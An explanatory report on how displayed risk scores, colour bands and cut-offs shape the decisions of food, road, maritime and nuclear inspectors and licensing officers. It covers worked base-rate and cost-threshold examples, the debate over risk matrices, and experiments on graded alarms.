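# How Displayed Risk Scores Affect Inspectors and Licensing Officers

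## What a risk score is and where officials see one

A risk score is a number computed from data that estimates how likely a business, person or application is to break a rule or cause harm. Regulators use them because they oversee far more kitchens, lorries and applications than their staff can examine closely. *Why regulators assess risk differently* (Borraz, Beaussier and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice back about thirty years to the UK's workplace safety inspectorate, and since 2008 almost all UK regulators have had a legal duty to inspect and enforce according to risk. The official who handles a case, at a desk or at the roadside, seldom sees the calculation and instead sees a number, a word, a colour or a place in a list.

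Suppose that a town's food inspector opens her computer on a Monday and finds this list (the town, the businesses and all the figures are invented):

| Business | Chance of a serious breach | Level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Grill | 34% | Red | Two breaches at last visit; new manager |
| Station Café | 19% | Amber | No visit for three years; handles raw meat |
| Mill Lane Bakery | 6% | Green | Clean record; low-risk products |

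The 34% is the risk score. "Red" is the *risk level*, the word, colour or band that the official sees in place of the score or beside it. The *cut-off* is the score at which one level ends and the next begins, here 15% for amber and 30% for red. The next section covers how agencies choose cut-offs.

To interpret a score of 34%, the inspector needs to know the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the predicted problem is present, but the screen doesn't show it. If 12 in every 100 food businesses in town have a serious breach, Harbour Grill is nearly three times as likely as the average business to have one, though it is still more likely not to. She also needs to know the scores' *calibration*, which is how closely the stated risk matches the actual risk. If the scores are well calibrated, about 34 in every 100 businesses given 34% will turn out to have a serious breach. Her manager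 will probably track the *hit rate* instead, which is the share of inspections that find the problem inspectors were looking for. A good hit rate doesn't prove that the scores are well calibrated. If the software ranks the businesses correctly but doubles every percentage, an inspector who works from the top of the list will find just as many breaches as she would with accurate percentages.

The other terms describe how she responds to the scores. Suppose a customer has called to report mice at the bakery, which is marked green. If she goes there first, she makes an *override*, a decision that departs from what the score or risk level suggests. She may well be right, since the score doesn't include the customer's report. If she ignores the call because the bakery is green, she shows *automation bias*, which means giving a computer's output more weight than it deserves, and so following its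 errors or failing to look for contrary evidence. If she acts on Harbour Grill's red rating because she has never trusted the owner, but ignores the Station Café's amber rating because she is fond of the place, she shows *selective adherence*, which means following a computer's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes.

The score can also affect her judgement once she is in the kitchen. She might have put the risk at Harbour Grill at 15% if she hadn't seen the score, but after reading 34%, she says 30%. Psychologists call this effect of a first figure on a later judgement *anchoring*. *Confirmation bias* is the habit of looking for, and giving weight to, evidence that fits a first impression, as when she opens every fridge at the grill and only one at the bakery. Her manager could guard against both by *blinding*, or keeping the score from the person who judges the case.

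Real screens are similar to this one. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record, published in February 2024, describes a machine-learning tool that some local authorities began to pilot in April 2022. For a business awaiting its first inspection, the tool gives a predicted hygiene rating from 0 to 5, a prediction of compliant or not, and the probability that the business complies, which would be 66% for Harbour Grill.

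### Two decisions and four jobs

A score can influence which kitchen, lorry or ship an official inspects, and also whether the official grants a licence, refuses it, imposes a fine or closes the premises. Visa work, including the UK rating that a later section covers, mostly involves the second kind of decision, where errors can be more serious and harder to detect. An inspector wrongly sent to a clean kitchen loses a morning but discovers the mistake during the visit. If a score wrongly leads an officer to refuse a licence, the applicant can lose their livelihood, and the mistake often goes undiscovered because the applicant never gets the chance to show that they would have followed the rules.

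Agencies tend to assume that a score built to choose which businesses to inspect will not influence the inspection itself. The Food Standards Agency wrote that its predictions should not affect how an inspector assesses a business on the day. But it also listed, as a risk of the same tool, that inspectors who had seen a prediction might view the business differently before inspecting it.

In either decision, a score can be used in four ways, which leave the official with very different amounts of discretion. In *routing*, software uses the score to decide which official or queue gets a case, whether or not the official sees the score. Harbour Grill might go to a senior inspector who isn't told why. In *ranking*, the inspector sees cases in order of risk and works down the list as far as her week allows. In *advising*, the score appears as a label, such as "inspect", that she is free to disregard.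 In *blocking*, a licensing officer who wants to approve an applicant rated red can't issue the licence until a supervisor agrees. An official can ignore advice, but she can't ignore a score that has already determined which cases she gets, or override a block on her own. A finding that "officials ignore the score" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the score was used.

### Four displays in use

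In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) scores companies that run lorries and buses. DVSA's *Use the Operator Compliance Risk Score (OCRS) system* sets out the method. Each defect or offence earns points according to its seriousness, such as 200 for brakes, tyres or steering so faulty that the vehicle must come off the road at once, and 25 for failing the annual test on a lesser matter. DVSA counts points from the past year in full, those from the year before at three quarters and those from the year before that at half, then divides the total by the number of encounters. A clean inspection lowers the score because it adds an encounter but no points. In the agency's example, 350 points over six encounters give a score of 58.33. On the combined scale, a score of 10 or less is green, above 10 and up to 25 is amber, and above 25 is red. Operators on whom DVSA has no data from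 the past three years are grey, and members of its "earned recognition" scheme, for firms that monitor their own standards, are blue.

So a score of 58.33 does not mean a 58% chance of any outcome. Nobody can test it for calibration in the sense given above, but one can check whether red operators go on to do worse than green ones. According to VOSA's *OCRS update* (2014), a notice from DVSA's predecessor, the system used "predictive scoring" until October 2012, when the agency replaced it with the grey band because the predictions did not always reflect an operator's real risk.

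The colour matters most at the roadside, where examiners use the combined score to choose which vehicles to inspect, a change DVSA announced in *Improving the OCRS system for vehicle operators* (2016). The colour can also lead DVSA to check an operator's records or visit its premises. Operators can read their own reports, but a driver stopped on the road cannot learn the band without proving that they are the owner or the named operator. DVSA's privacy notice, *Operator compliance risk score (OCRS)* (updated May 2026), lists other recipients, including the Metropolitan Police, who receive the band on request, and the Office of the Traffic Commissioner, which deals with operators' licences, so data gathered to choose inspections also reaches officials who make licensing decisions.

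A colour band can also hide how high the underlying score is. DVSA's *Operator Compliance Risk Score* includes a sample report for an imaginary company with a traffic score of 29.96, just below the red cut-off of 30 for that category. The calculated band is amber, but the final band is green because it takes into account the company's combined score, which is low.

**Trucks in the United States.** The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) gives every registered trucking company a score from 1 to 100, which roadside inspectors see with a recommendation. FMCSA's *Inspection Selection System (ISS) for Compliance Safety Accountability (CSA)* (2012) sets the recommendation at "Inspect" for scores of 75 and above, "Optional" for 50 to 74, and "Pass" for anything lower. The agency describes these recommendations as "simply guidelines". The score is based on how each company ranks against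 its peers in seven categories, such as vehicle maintenance and drivers' hours. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) keeps the same seven categories.

The value ranks companies for inspection, and a company can rank high for reasons unrelated to its conduct. Companies under an order to stop operating get 100. Each month FMCSA also randomly picks 1% of the companies on which it has too little data, about 10,000 of them, and sets their value to 99. The rest of that group get at least 50 because the agency wants more inspections where it knows little, so a company without a record cannot get a "Pass". An inspector who reads 99 as "almost certainly unsafe" may therefore be looking at a company that was picked at random. FMCSA anticipated this problem, so whenever the value appears, a message beside it shows whether it is based on safety data or on a lack of data.

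PrePass Safety Alliance, which operates a scheme that lets approved trucks drive past inspection stations, also uses the same number as a preliminary guide to which trucks may qualify, according to its *What is the Inspection Selection System (ISS)?* (2020). Inspectors keep some discretion over the trucks that come in. The State of South Dakota's *Commercial Vehicle Inspections* page lists a vehicle's visible condition, along with the computer system, as a reason to select it.

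Port State control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among European countries and Canada, classes every ship as high, standard or low risk. According to the shipping association BIMCO (2018), a ship with five or more points is high risk, while a low-risk ship must meet every criterion on a list. One criterion, given in the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*, is that no inspection in the past 36 months found more than five defects.

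A ship's risk level determines when it is next due for inspection. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36. According to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals* page, the port authority must inspect the ship at its next call once that period has ended, and may inspect it earlier if it sees reason to. On that account, officials can inspect a ship more than its level requires, but not less. A shared database called THETIS shows national authorities which ships are due and recalculates every profile overnight. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile* page, inspections of other ships under the same management can change the result, so a ship's level may change while it is at sea. Anyone can work out a profile with the Paris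 MoU's public calculator.

**Nuclear reactors in the United States.** Unlike the other three displays, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) colours often grade something that inspectors have already found. In the NRC's *ROP Framework*, the guide to its Reactor Oversight Process, a finding is green if its safety significance is very low, white if low to moderate, yellow if substantial and red if high. The same four colours apply to figures that plant operators report each quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. The findings and figures together determine a plant's column in an "action matrix". The NRC manual lists five columns, from "Licensee Response" to "Unacceptable Performance".

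The NRC must carry out supplemental inspections after white, yellow or red findings, according to the trade journal Power Magazine. If a plant's performance declines further, the NRC can issue a formal order or suspend the operating licence, so the colours bear on both inspection and licensing decisions. The NRC posts the colours and the underlying figures on its website, except those on plant security.

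### The same food business in four countries

An agency that builds a risk score must decide what counts as risk, and agencies with the same legal duty have decided differently. Borraz and colleagues compared food inspection in England, Germany, France and the Netherlands, using 50 interviews, a survey and official documents. A 2004 EU regulation required all four to inspect "on a risk basis". It listed factors to consider, including the hazard of the food and the past record of the business, but let each country decide how to combine them.

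England and Germany add points. In England hazard can contribute 117 of a possible 172, and the inspector's view of compliance and management the other 55. Germany splits 200 points into 120 for hazard and 80 for conduct. France multiplies: a figure of 10 to 40 for the type of activity, times 1 to 4 for the volume of production, times 1 or 2 for the sensitivity of the consumers, times 1 to 4 for past compliance. The Dutch authority, from 2007, left hazard out altogether. It coloured businesses green, amber or red by the offences found in the previous two years, and white if it had not inspected them in that time. (White at an American reactor is one step worse than green; white in a Dutch kitchen meant that no inspector had been there lately.)

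Applying all four models to two businesses shows the difference. Both make high-hazard food, but one is large, supplies vulnerable consumers and has a perfect record, while the other is small, has ordinary customers and has the worst possible record.

| Country | Large plant, perfect record | Small plant, worst record |
|---|---|---|
| France | 320 | 160 |
| England | 117 | 135 |
| Germany | 120 | 180 |
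| Netherlands, under the colour scheme | Green | Red |

The French figures come from a worked example by Borraz and colleagues. The English and German figures follow from the points tables they reprint, assuming both plants get the maximum score for the hazard of the food. A French inspector would visit the large plant first, while the other three would start with the small one.

Officials disagree about how to weigh the chance of a breach against the damage it would do, and inspection data cannot settle the question. The Dutch authority held that a business which fully complies should pose no risk to consumers, whatever it makes. A French inspector argued that scale matters, because a bad restaurant might make 40 people ill and a bad factory far more. An official at the English regulator complained that a kitchen supplying a hospital can never leave the highest category, however well its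 staff run it.

Borraz and colleagues attribute much of the variation to law and to how each country's food industry organises itself. French inspectors feared that judging an operator's willingness to comply would invite charges of discrimination, whereas a hazard score follows automatically from the type of business. German inspectorates wanted a long, codified list because companies can challenge inspections in court. Habit also affects scores. French inspectors told the researchers that they rarely give the best or worst grade for past compliance, so the one factor that reflects conduct varies less than the formula allows.

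The Dutch scheme failed because the authority made too few visits. Its number of inspections fell by about a quarter between 2010 and 2017, and by 2020 more than half of all food businesses were white. By then the authority had stopped using the colours as its main way to set priorities and had turned to studies of whole food chains, in which inspectors choose premises using their own judgement, or "gut feeling", as one inspector put it.

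These differences make it harder to count overrides as errors. A French inspector who visits a small, dirty plant instead of a large, spotless one departs from the French score, but her choice matches the English and German scores.

These displays raise two opposite worries wherever agencies introduce them. Officials may trust a score too much and repeat its mistakes, for reasons that laboratory experiments have tried to identify. Or they may disregard it, so that even a good score has no effect. The Food Standards Agency listed both as risks of the same tool.

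## How a probability becomes a colour: bands, cut-offs and base rates

In this example, which uses invented figures, a regulator is responsible for 10,000 premises, of which 1,000 are in serious breach today, a base rate of 10%. Its software gives each premises a well-calibrated probability of being in breach, and the inspector's screen shows that probability as a colour, with red starting at 30% and amber at 8%. A real regulator could not know the totals without inspecting every premises, but assuming them makes it possible to work out what each colour means.

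| Level | Premises | In breach | Share of the level in breach | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1,000 | 350 | 35% | 35% |
| Amber | 3,000 | 400 | 13% | 40% |
| Green | 6,000 | 250 | 4% | 25% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% |

Inspectors who visit all 1,000 red premises will find no serious breach at 650 of them (65%). They will also miss 650 of the 1,000 breaches (65%), because those are at amber and green premises. The two figures match only because there happen to be as many red premises as breaches. A red premises is still 8.4 times as likely to be in breach as a green one. Although the display is accurate, an inspector who keeps finding clean kitchens at red premises may wrongly decide that the software is useless, and a manager may wrongly assume that the serious offenders are all in red.

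Inspectors find 350 breaches in a thousand visits to red premises, compared with about 100 in a thousand visits to premises chosen at random. Statisticians call this ratio, here 3.5, the *lift*. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020), a review of risk tools in criminal justice, recommends lift for agencies that can act on only some of their cases. A more common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen premises in breach ranks above a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting as half. The AUC for the three colours is 0.73. *Forks Over Knives* cites 0.70 as one published standard for an "adequate" criminal justice tool, so the tool in this example isn't unusually bad.

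The meaning of red also depends on the base rate. Suppose a second regulator uses the same software and cut-offs without recalibrating them, and only 2% of its 10,000 premises are in breach. If red still covers 35% of the premises in breach and 7.2% of the compliant ones (650 of 9,000 in the first example), it will include 70 premises in breach and 708 compliant ones. The screen will look the same, but only 9% of red premises will be in breach.

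The base rate can also change with how the problem is defined, including the period it covers. Greene and colleagues describe a test of a tool for predicting violent reoffending in which the base rate was 15% over three and a half years, 31% over six and 43% over ten. An official can't tell whether a percentage is high without knowing what period it covers.

### When a visit is worth its cost

A cut-off can follow from what a visit costs and what it achieves. If a visit costs *C*, catching a breach is worth *V*, and the probability of a breach is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *V*. A visit is worth making when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

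*p* > *C* / *V*.

If a visit costs £400 and catching a breach is worth £4,000, the threshold is a 10% chance of a breach. After costs, the average visit gains £1,000 at red premises and £133 at amber ones, but loses £233 at green ones. Visiting all 3,000 amber premises would cost £1.2 million and catch breaches worth £1.6 million, so they are worth visiting, although most people would read amber as "medium" and assume that it can wait. Visiting every premises would only break even, because the base rate equals the threshold. The scores are useful here mainly for identifying the 6,000 green premises to leave alone.

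The calculation assumes that a visit always finds the breach. If inspectors find only 70% of breaches, the threshold rises to 14.3% and the average amber premises no longer qualifies. If the prospect of a visit also improves other businesses' behaviour, the threshold falls. The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. If every percentage were doubled, as in the previous section's example, inspectors would visit places where the real risk is 5%. Greene and colleagues warn that a high AUC doesn't show that probabilities are calibrated, since it measures only the order of the scores.

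Licensing needs a different threshold. A visit costs £400 whatever the inspector finds, but refusing a licence does its damage when the applicant would have complied. If a wrongful refusal costs *H* and preventing a breach is worth *V*, refusal is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *V*).

With *H* at £12,000 and *V* still at £4,000, the threshold is 75%. A 35% risk easily justifies a visit but is far too low to justify a refusal. When an agency passes its inspection colours on to licensing officials, as DVSA does with its operator bands, it gives them a cut-off chosen for deciding whether to inspect, a decision that is cheaper and easier to correct than a refusal.

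### The edge of a band

Two premises at 29% and 31% are almost the same case. On the figures above, a visit to the first has an expected gain of £760 and a visit to the second £840, a difference of only £80, but the first is amber and the second is red. A premises at 8% is also amber, although a visit there loses £80 on average, which is £840 worse than a visit to the premises at 29%. The inspector sees the same colour for both.

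The estimates behind the colours are also less precise than a sharp cut-off implies. One late entry in a business's record could move it from 29% to 31%. Greene and colleagues note that criminal justice tools generally don't show how uncertain a risk level is, so a judge can't tell a borderline "high" from a secure one. They add that a designer might label every probability from 50% to 99% as "high", which gives the same label to a person as likely as not to reoffend and one who almost certainly will.

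Why use bands at all? The usual reason is that they help practitioners interpret the result, and some American states, including Kentucky, require them. Greene and colleagues also see a gain in consistency, since two judges given the same raw probability may treat it differently. They cite a study of federal judges in New York who attached different probabilities to the same legal standards of proof, such as "preponderance of evidence". That study is awkward support for bands, however. The judges disagreed about what number a phrase stood for, and a judge who sees the word "high" faces the same difficulty. Greene and colleagues themselves report little evidence that risk levels lead to better-informed decisions. (The next section covers experiments on how people read words, numbers and colours.)

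Word labels also make it hard to compare tools. In *State v. Gordon*, a case before the Iowa Supreme Court, a tool with three categories rated a man "high" risk for sexual reoffending, while another with five categories rated him "average". Nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the tools produced different estimates of his risk or only used different cut-offs.

Printing the range beside the label removes some of this ambiguity. The UK's National Risk Register, which covers emergencies such as floods, does this for likelihood. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes three of its consecutive bands as 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5% and 5% to 25%. An inspector who saw "amber, 8% to 30%" would know that most of the band lies above the 10% threshold, but not where in the band a particular kitchen falls.

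### Red as a probability and red as a rank

The 1,000 red premises in the example can be defined by an absolute level, as those with a risk of 30% or more, or by relative rank, as the riskiest tenth. The two definitions give different results when risk changes. Suppose a hygiene campaign halves the probability of a breach at every premises. Under the absolute definition, a premises stays red only if its risk used to be at least 60%, so almost none remain red. Under the relative definition, every premises keeps its colour, but only 17.5% of the 1,000 red premises are now in breach. The next 3,000 stay amber with a risk of 6.7%, so visits to them that were worthwhile last year now lose money.

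FMCSA's truck scores are largely relative, so some companies would still rank near the top if the whole industry became safer.

A relative level suits an agency with a fixed number of visits to make, but it can mislead when the outcome is rare. Greene and colleagues mention a pretrial release tool in whose data 3.8% of people were arrested for a violent crime. A group with three and a half times the average risk, like red in the example, would have a risk of only 13%. Greene and colleagues question whether it is fair to act against the top few per cent of people when even their absolute risk is low. A ranked list also doesn't show absolute risk, since the first and second names could have probabilities of 99% and 1%.

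Staff numbers often determine the cut-off in practice. Suppose a regulator can make 1,000 visits a year and marks the premises it will visit in red. It then loses half its inspectors and raises the cut-off until only 500 premises are red. If those 500 include 195 breaches, the breach rate in red rises from 35% to 39%. The other 500 premises, with 155 breaches, move to amber, where the rate rises from 13% to 16%. Both colours then indicate a higher risk, although nothing has changed in any kitchen. If the regulator instead hires more inspectors and moves the 1,000 riskiest amber premises into red, and these include 200 breaches, the breach rate falls to 27.5% in red and 10% in amber. An owner whose premises moves from red to amber after a budget cut may think the regulator has noticed an improvement.

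According to Greene and colleagues, criminal justice agencies often adjust a tool's predictions until the spread of scores matches what they want or expect. The researchers find this understandable, since a tool that rated 90% of people "high" would not help allocate supervision. Designers also vary cut-offs between groups. A tool for Minnesota's prisons has four risk levels, with cut-offs that differ by gender and type of offence, so the same level covers different probabilities for men and women.

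It would be clearer to separate the 10% mark, above which a visit is worth making, from the point on the list where this year's visits run out. With staff for 1,000 visits, that point is at 30%. The amber premises between the two are worth inspecting, but the regulator lacks the staff to inspect them. A minister who sees 3,000 premises labelled "medium" cannot tell this from the display.

### Showing only the highest of several scores

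A company may hold one licence for several sites, and the official who deals with the licence may see only the highest-risk colour among them. If each site has a 10% chance of being red, independently of the others, a licence covering five sites has a 41% chance of showing red (1 − 0.9^5). Companies with more sites are therefore more likely to show red, even when every site is equally well run.

| Sites under one licence | Chance that the holder shows red |
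|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the sites of a red five-site company resemble the 10,000 premises above, on average only 1.2 of the five are red, and a site picked at random has a 14% chance of being in breach. For a red company with only one site, that chance is 35%. However, the chance that at least one of the five sites is in breach is 55%, compared with 31% for a five-site company that isn't red. The colour is therefore of some use to an official deciding whether to look for a problem somewhere in the company. But an official who uses it to judge how the company runs its kitchens will penalise companies for their size.

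The 41% figure is for sites whose scores are independent. Sites under one owner share managers, suppliers and training, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If all five always had the same colour, the company would show red 10% of the time. Most real companies would fall between 10% and 41%. The same arithmetic applies when one person or business has several scores for different kinds of harm, as in the child-protection tools that a later section covers.

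### The dispute over risk matrices

The calculations so far have treated every breach as equally harmful. Many organisations also rate how severe the harm would be, and combine likelihood and severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid with one along each side and a colour in each cell. An event rated "unlikely" and "catastrophic" might be amber.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of risk matrices. Cox argues that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher. Their categories are a poor guide to spending, and because the ratings require judgement, two people may rate the same hazard in opposite ways.

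A single rating in a risk matrix can cover risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls *range compression*. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance, for example, one sample likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, and one sample severity band runs from 1 to 10 deaths (counting injuries as fractions of a death). If risk is likelihood times severity, the expected toll at the top of the cell where these bands meet is 100 times the toll at the bottom.

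The wrong rankings arise because the cells have straight edges, while points of equal risk lie on a curve. If both ratings run from 0 to 1 and risk is again their product, a hazard half as likely but twice as severe has the same risk. The curve joining such points has to cut across the cells. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, describes three modest properties that Cox wanted a matrix to have. Every red point should have a higher risk than every green point. A small increase in both likelihood and severity shouldn't take a hazard straight from green to red. And cells that cover equal risks should, as far as possible, share a colour, at least at the red and green extremes. Cox concluded that only one scheme for a three-by-three grid in three colours has all three properties: green along the whole bottom row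 and left-hand column, red in the top right corner, and yellow in the remaining three cells.

Even that scheme ranks some hazards wrongly. If the cells divide at one third and two thirds, a hazard with likelihood 0.32 and severity 0.95 is green despite a risk of 0.30, while one at 0.35 on both scales is yellow with a risk of only 0.12. Many organisations don't use a consistent scheme. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised in the petroleum engineering journal JPT, found that most assigned colours illogically, so that some red cells carried less risk than some yellow ones.

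Cox describes risk matrices as "worse than useless" for hazards whose severity falls as their likelihood rises. For example, a two-by-two grid might divide both scales at 0.5 and be used to rate hazards whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is rated "low", and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 is rated "medium", but its risk is only 0.035. Every "medium" risk in this set is smaller than every "low" one, so an official would do better choosing between them at random. Severe hazards are often the less likely ones, because organisations work hard to make their worst hazards rare.

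Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on real data by placing 12 infections that can pass through blood transfusions in a matrix, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. But every infection rated "medium" had a higher calculated risk than every one rated "low". Reversed rankings appeared only after the researchers added four invented hazards from a curve fitted to the data. At least for this set of hazards, the evidence strongly supports Cox's claim about range compression but gives weaker support to his claim about reversed rankings.

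Some critics would drop risk matrices altogether. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk software, objects that a sample matrix from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, which is like calling 70 degrees twice as hot as 35.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, makes the more basic objection that likelihood and severity don't determine a colour until somebody decides how much each outcome matters. He simulates the cost of earthquake damage over 20 years. A decision maker who counts any cost above 20 units as a loss should see a significant risk, but one who sets that point above about 28 should see none, although both face the same earthquakes. The £4,000 in the cut-off rule is the same kind of judgement, except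 that anyone can see and dispute it. Defenders of matrices often say they use them because they lack data. Wall replies that the experts who fill in the grid would do better to help build a model.

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017), who also promotes risk software with a matrix builder, accepts Cox's criticisms but says that most of them matter only when people use a matrix on its own. He argues that any tool will give some unequal risks the same rating, and that a top-ten hazard needs attention whether it ranks third or fourth. He thinks the discussion a matrix prompts about what could go wrong can be more useful than the rating. In his example of a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen, the assessors first call a slip "unlikely", then check the incident reports, find more than seven slips in ten years and raise the rating from "very low" to "low". Talbot adds that the leak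 is worth fixing anyway because a plumber is cheap. This supports Cox's point about spending, since the colour doesn't include the cost of acting.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cox ended by asking for caution and careful explanation of the judgements inside a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues also accept matrices as a way to start a discussion, provided the results "inform, but not drive" decisions. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, credits matrices with adding structure and consistency, but requires each level of output to have an unambiguous and preferably numerical meaning. Sutherland and colleagues point out that most published criticism concerns matrices with numbers on both axes, and that researchers have written little about those that use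 only words.

Replacing the numbers with words avoids the mathematical objections but leaves more to the assessor's judgement. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if they define each risk and category precisely, though he offers no data. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied ratings of leisure activities and travel, and found that different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection, which they traced to people's beliefs and views of the world. A workshop can bring such disagreements into the open, which is the best argument for using a matrix there. An inspector who sees only the final colour took no part in that discussion and can't tell which ratings of likelihood and severity produced the colour.

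## Experiments on numbers, words and colours

Researchers isolate the effect of a display by giving different groups the same case with the same risk and changing only how they present the risk. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the presentation caused the difference. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students, paid volunteers or people called for jury duty. Some were psychiatrists and psychologists judging whether to release patients from hospital, a decision closer to licensing than to inspection. None were food inspectors, visa officers or licensing staff, so applying the results to them takes some guesswork.

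### What an amber level changes

The most recent experiment casts some doubt on the idea that more levels help. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students at Tsinghua University in China to search X-ray images of baggage for weapons and blades, with advice from a simulated detector. Three bags in ten held a forbidden item. For one block of 100 images, the detector was a *two-state alarm*, which labelled every bag "Danger" or "Safe". For another block, it was a *graded alarm*, which also used the labels "Warning" and "Possible safe" for bags where its confidence was lower. Each group of students worked with a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they were aware of its accuracy.

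Zhou scored the students on *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. To calculate it, one converts the share of dangerous bags a person flags and the share of safe bags they flag to positions on a normal curve, then subtracts the second position from the first. Guessing scores zero. The 90% detector, working alone, flagged 27 of 30 dangerous bags and 7 of 70 safe ones, which gives 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56.

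Students who used that detector with two labels scored about 11% higher than the detector alone. With four labels, students averaged only 1.87, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. They must have overridden the detector many times when it was right. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two kinds of alarm produced no significant difference. The harm at 90% is surprising because the extra labels appeared on only about 16 bags in 100. Each group had only six students, so this effect could easily disappear in a larger experiment.

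Older experiments found more favourable results for graded alarms, which researchers designed to reduce the *cry-wolf effect*, where people respond late or stop responding after enough false alarms. Engineers who fear missing a fault set a low cut-off, so the alarm sounds at even slight signs of a fault. If faults are rare, most of these alarms are false.

How people respond depends on the share of alarms that turn out to be real, which for an inspector would be the share of visits to red premises that find a breach. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found that only 8% of participants answered nearly all alarms when half were real, compared with 90% of participants when 90% were real. Between those rates, many people answer alarms roughly in proportion to how often they are real, which is a poor strategy. If 70% of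 alarms are real and both kinds of error are equally bad, answering all of them is wrong 30% of the time, while answering a random 70% is wrong 42% of the time. Considerably more participants ignored almost all alarms once fewer than 40% were real. The display in the previous section's example falls in that range even though it is reasonably accurate, because only 35% of red premises were in breach.

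False alarms can also make people trust green ratings less. According to *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), false alarms affect both how people respond to an alert and how far they relax their precautions when there isn't one. An inspector who keeps finding clean kitchens at red premises may therefore start checking green ones too.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested whether an intermediate alarm level helps. Sixty paid participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they did subtractions to order supplies while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. The study compared a two-state alarm with a graded one, and both flagged 68 of every 100 containers. The two-state alarm showed red for all 68, of which 43% were faulty. The graded alarm showed red for 16, of which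 88% were faulty, and amber for 52, of which 29% were faulty.

Participants who had no other information answered about 70% of the two-state alarms. With the graded alarm, they answered 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the amber ones, or 47% overall. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm, even though they answered fewer alerts, because the ones they ignored were mostly false.

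In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 master's students the same kind of task with two, three or four alarm levels. After a practice round, they told the students how often each colour was right.

| Display | Colour | Share really faulty | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
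| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

These counts imply that students made about 22 unnecessary repairs with two levels, 11 with three and 9 with four. They also imply that students left alone about 13, 12 and 9 flagged faults, a much smaller drop, and Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference in missed faults. The graded alarms saved effort, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they made the plant safer.

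Students with four levels treated yellow almost exactly like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were mentally reducing the four levels to two, and that a two-state alarm with a higher cut-off would therefore work just as well. A later Berlin experiment with 60 students supported this. A strict two-state alarm, whose reds were right 69% of the time, left the fewest faults unrepaired, even though it stayed green for more faulty containers than the other displays. Students took its alarms seriously enough to make up for the faults it missed. The four-level alarm also helped them tell real faults from false alarms better than the ordinary two-state alarm did, but the three-level alarm, the closest to a traffic light, brought no clear improvement.

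All these results depend on the penalties for mistakes. Participants in Berlin lost two points for each unnecessary repair and each missed fault, so an alert was worth answering only if it was more likely than not to be real. With the two-state alarm, answering all 68 alerts would have led to 39 errors and ignoring them all to 29, so the people who "cried off" were making a sensible choice.

Food inspectors face a different trade-off. At the previous section's 10% threshold, even the 18% warnings that students ignored would justify a visit. An amber level leads people to save their effort for red cases, which is only useful if amber cases can wait.

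Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no advantage in three levels over two when they tested alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft. They also defended false alarms, because alerts that tended to miss conflicts appeared more harmful, and accuracy improved when there were four false alarms for every miss. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels showed how far apart the aircraft were, not how likely the alert was to be right.

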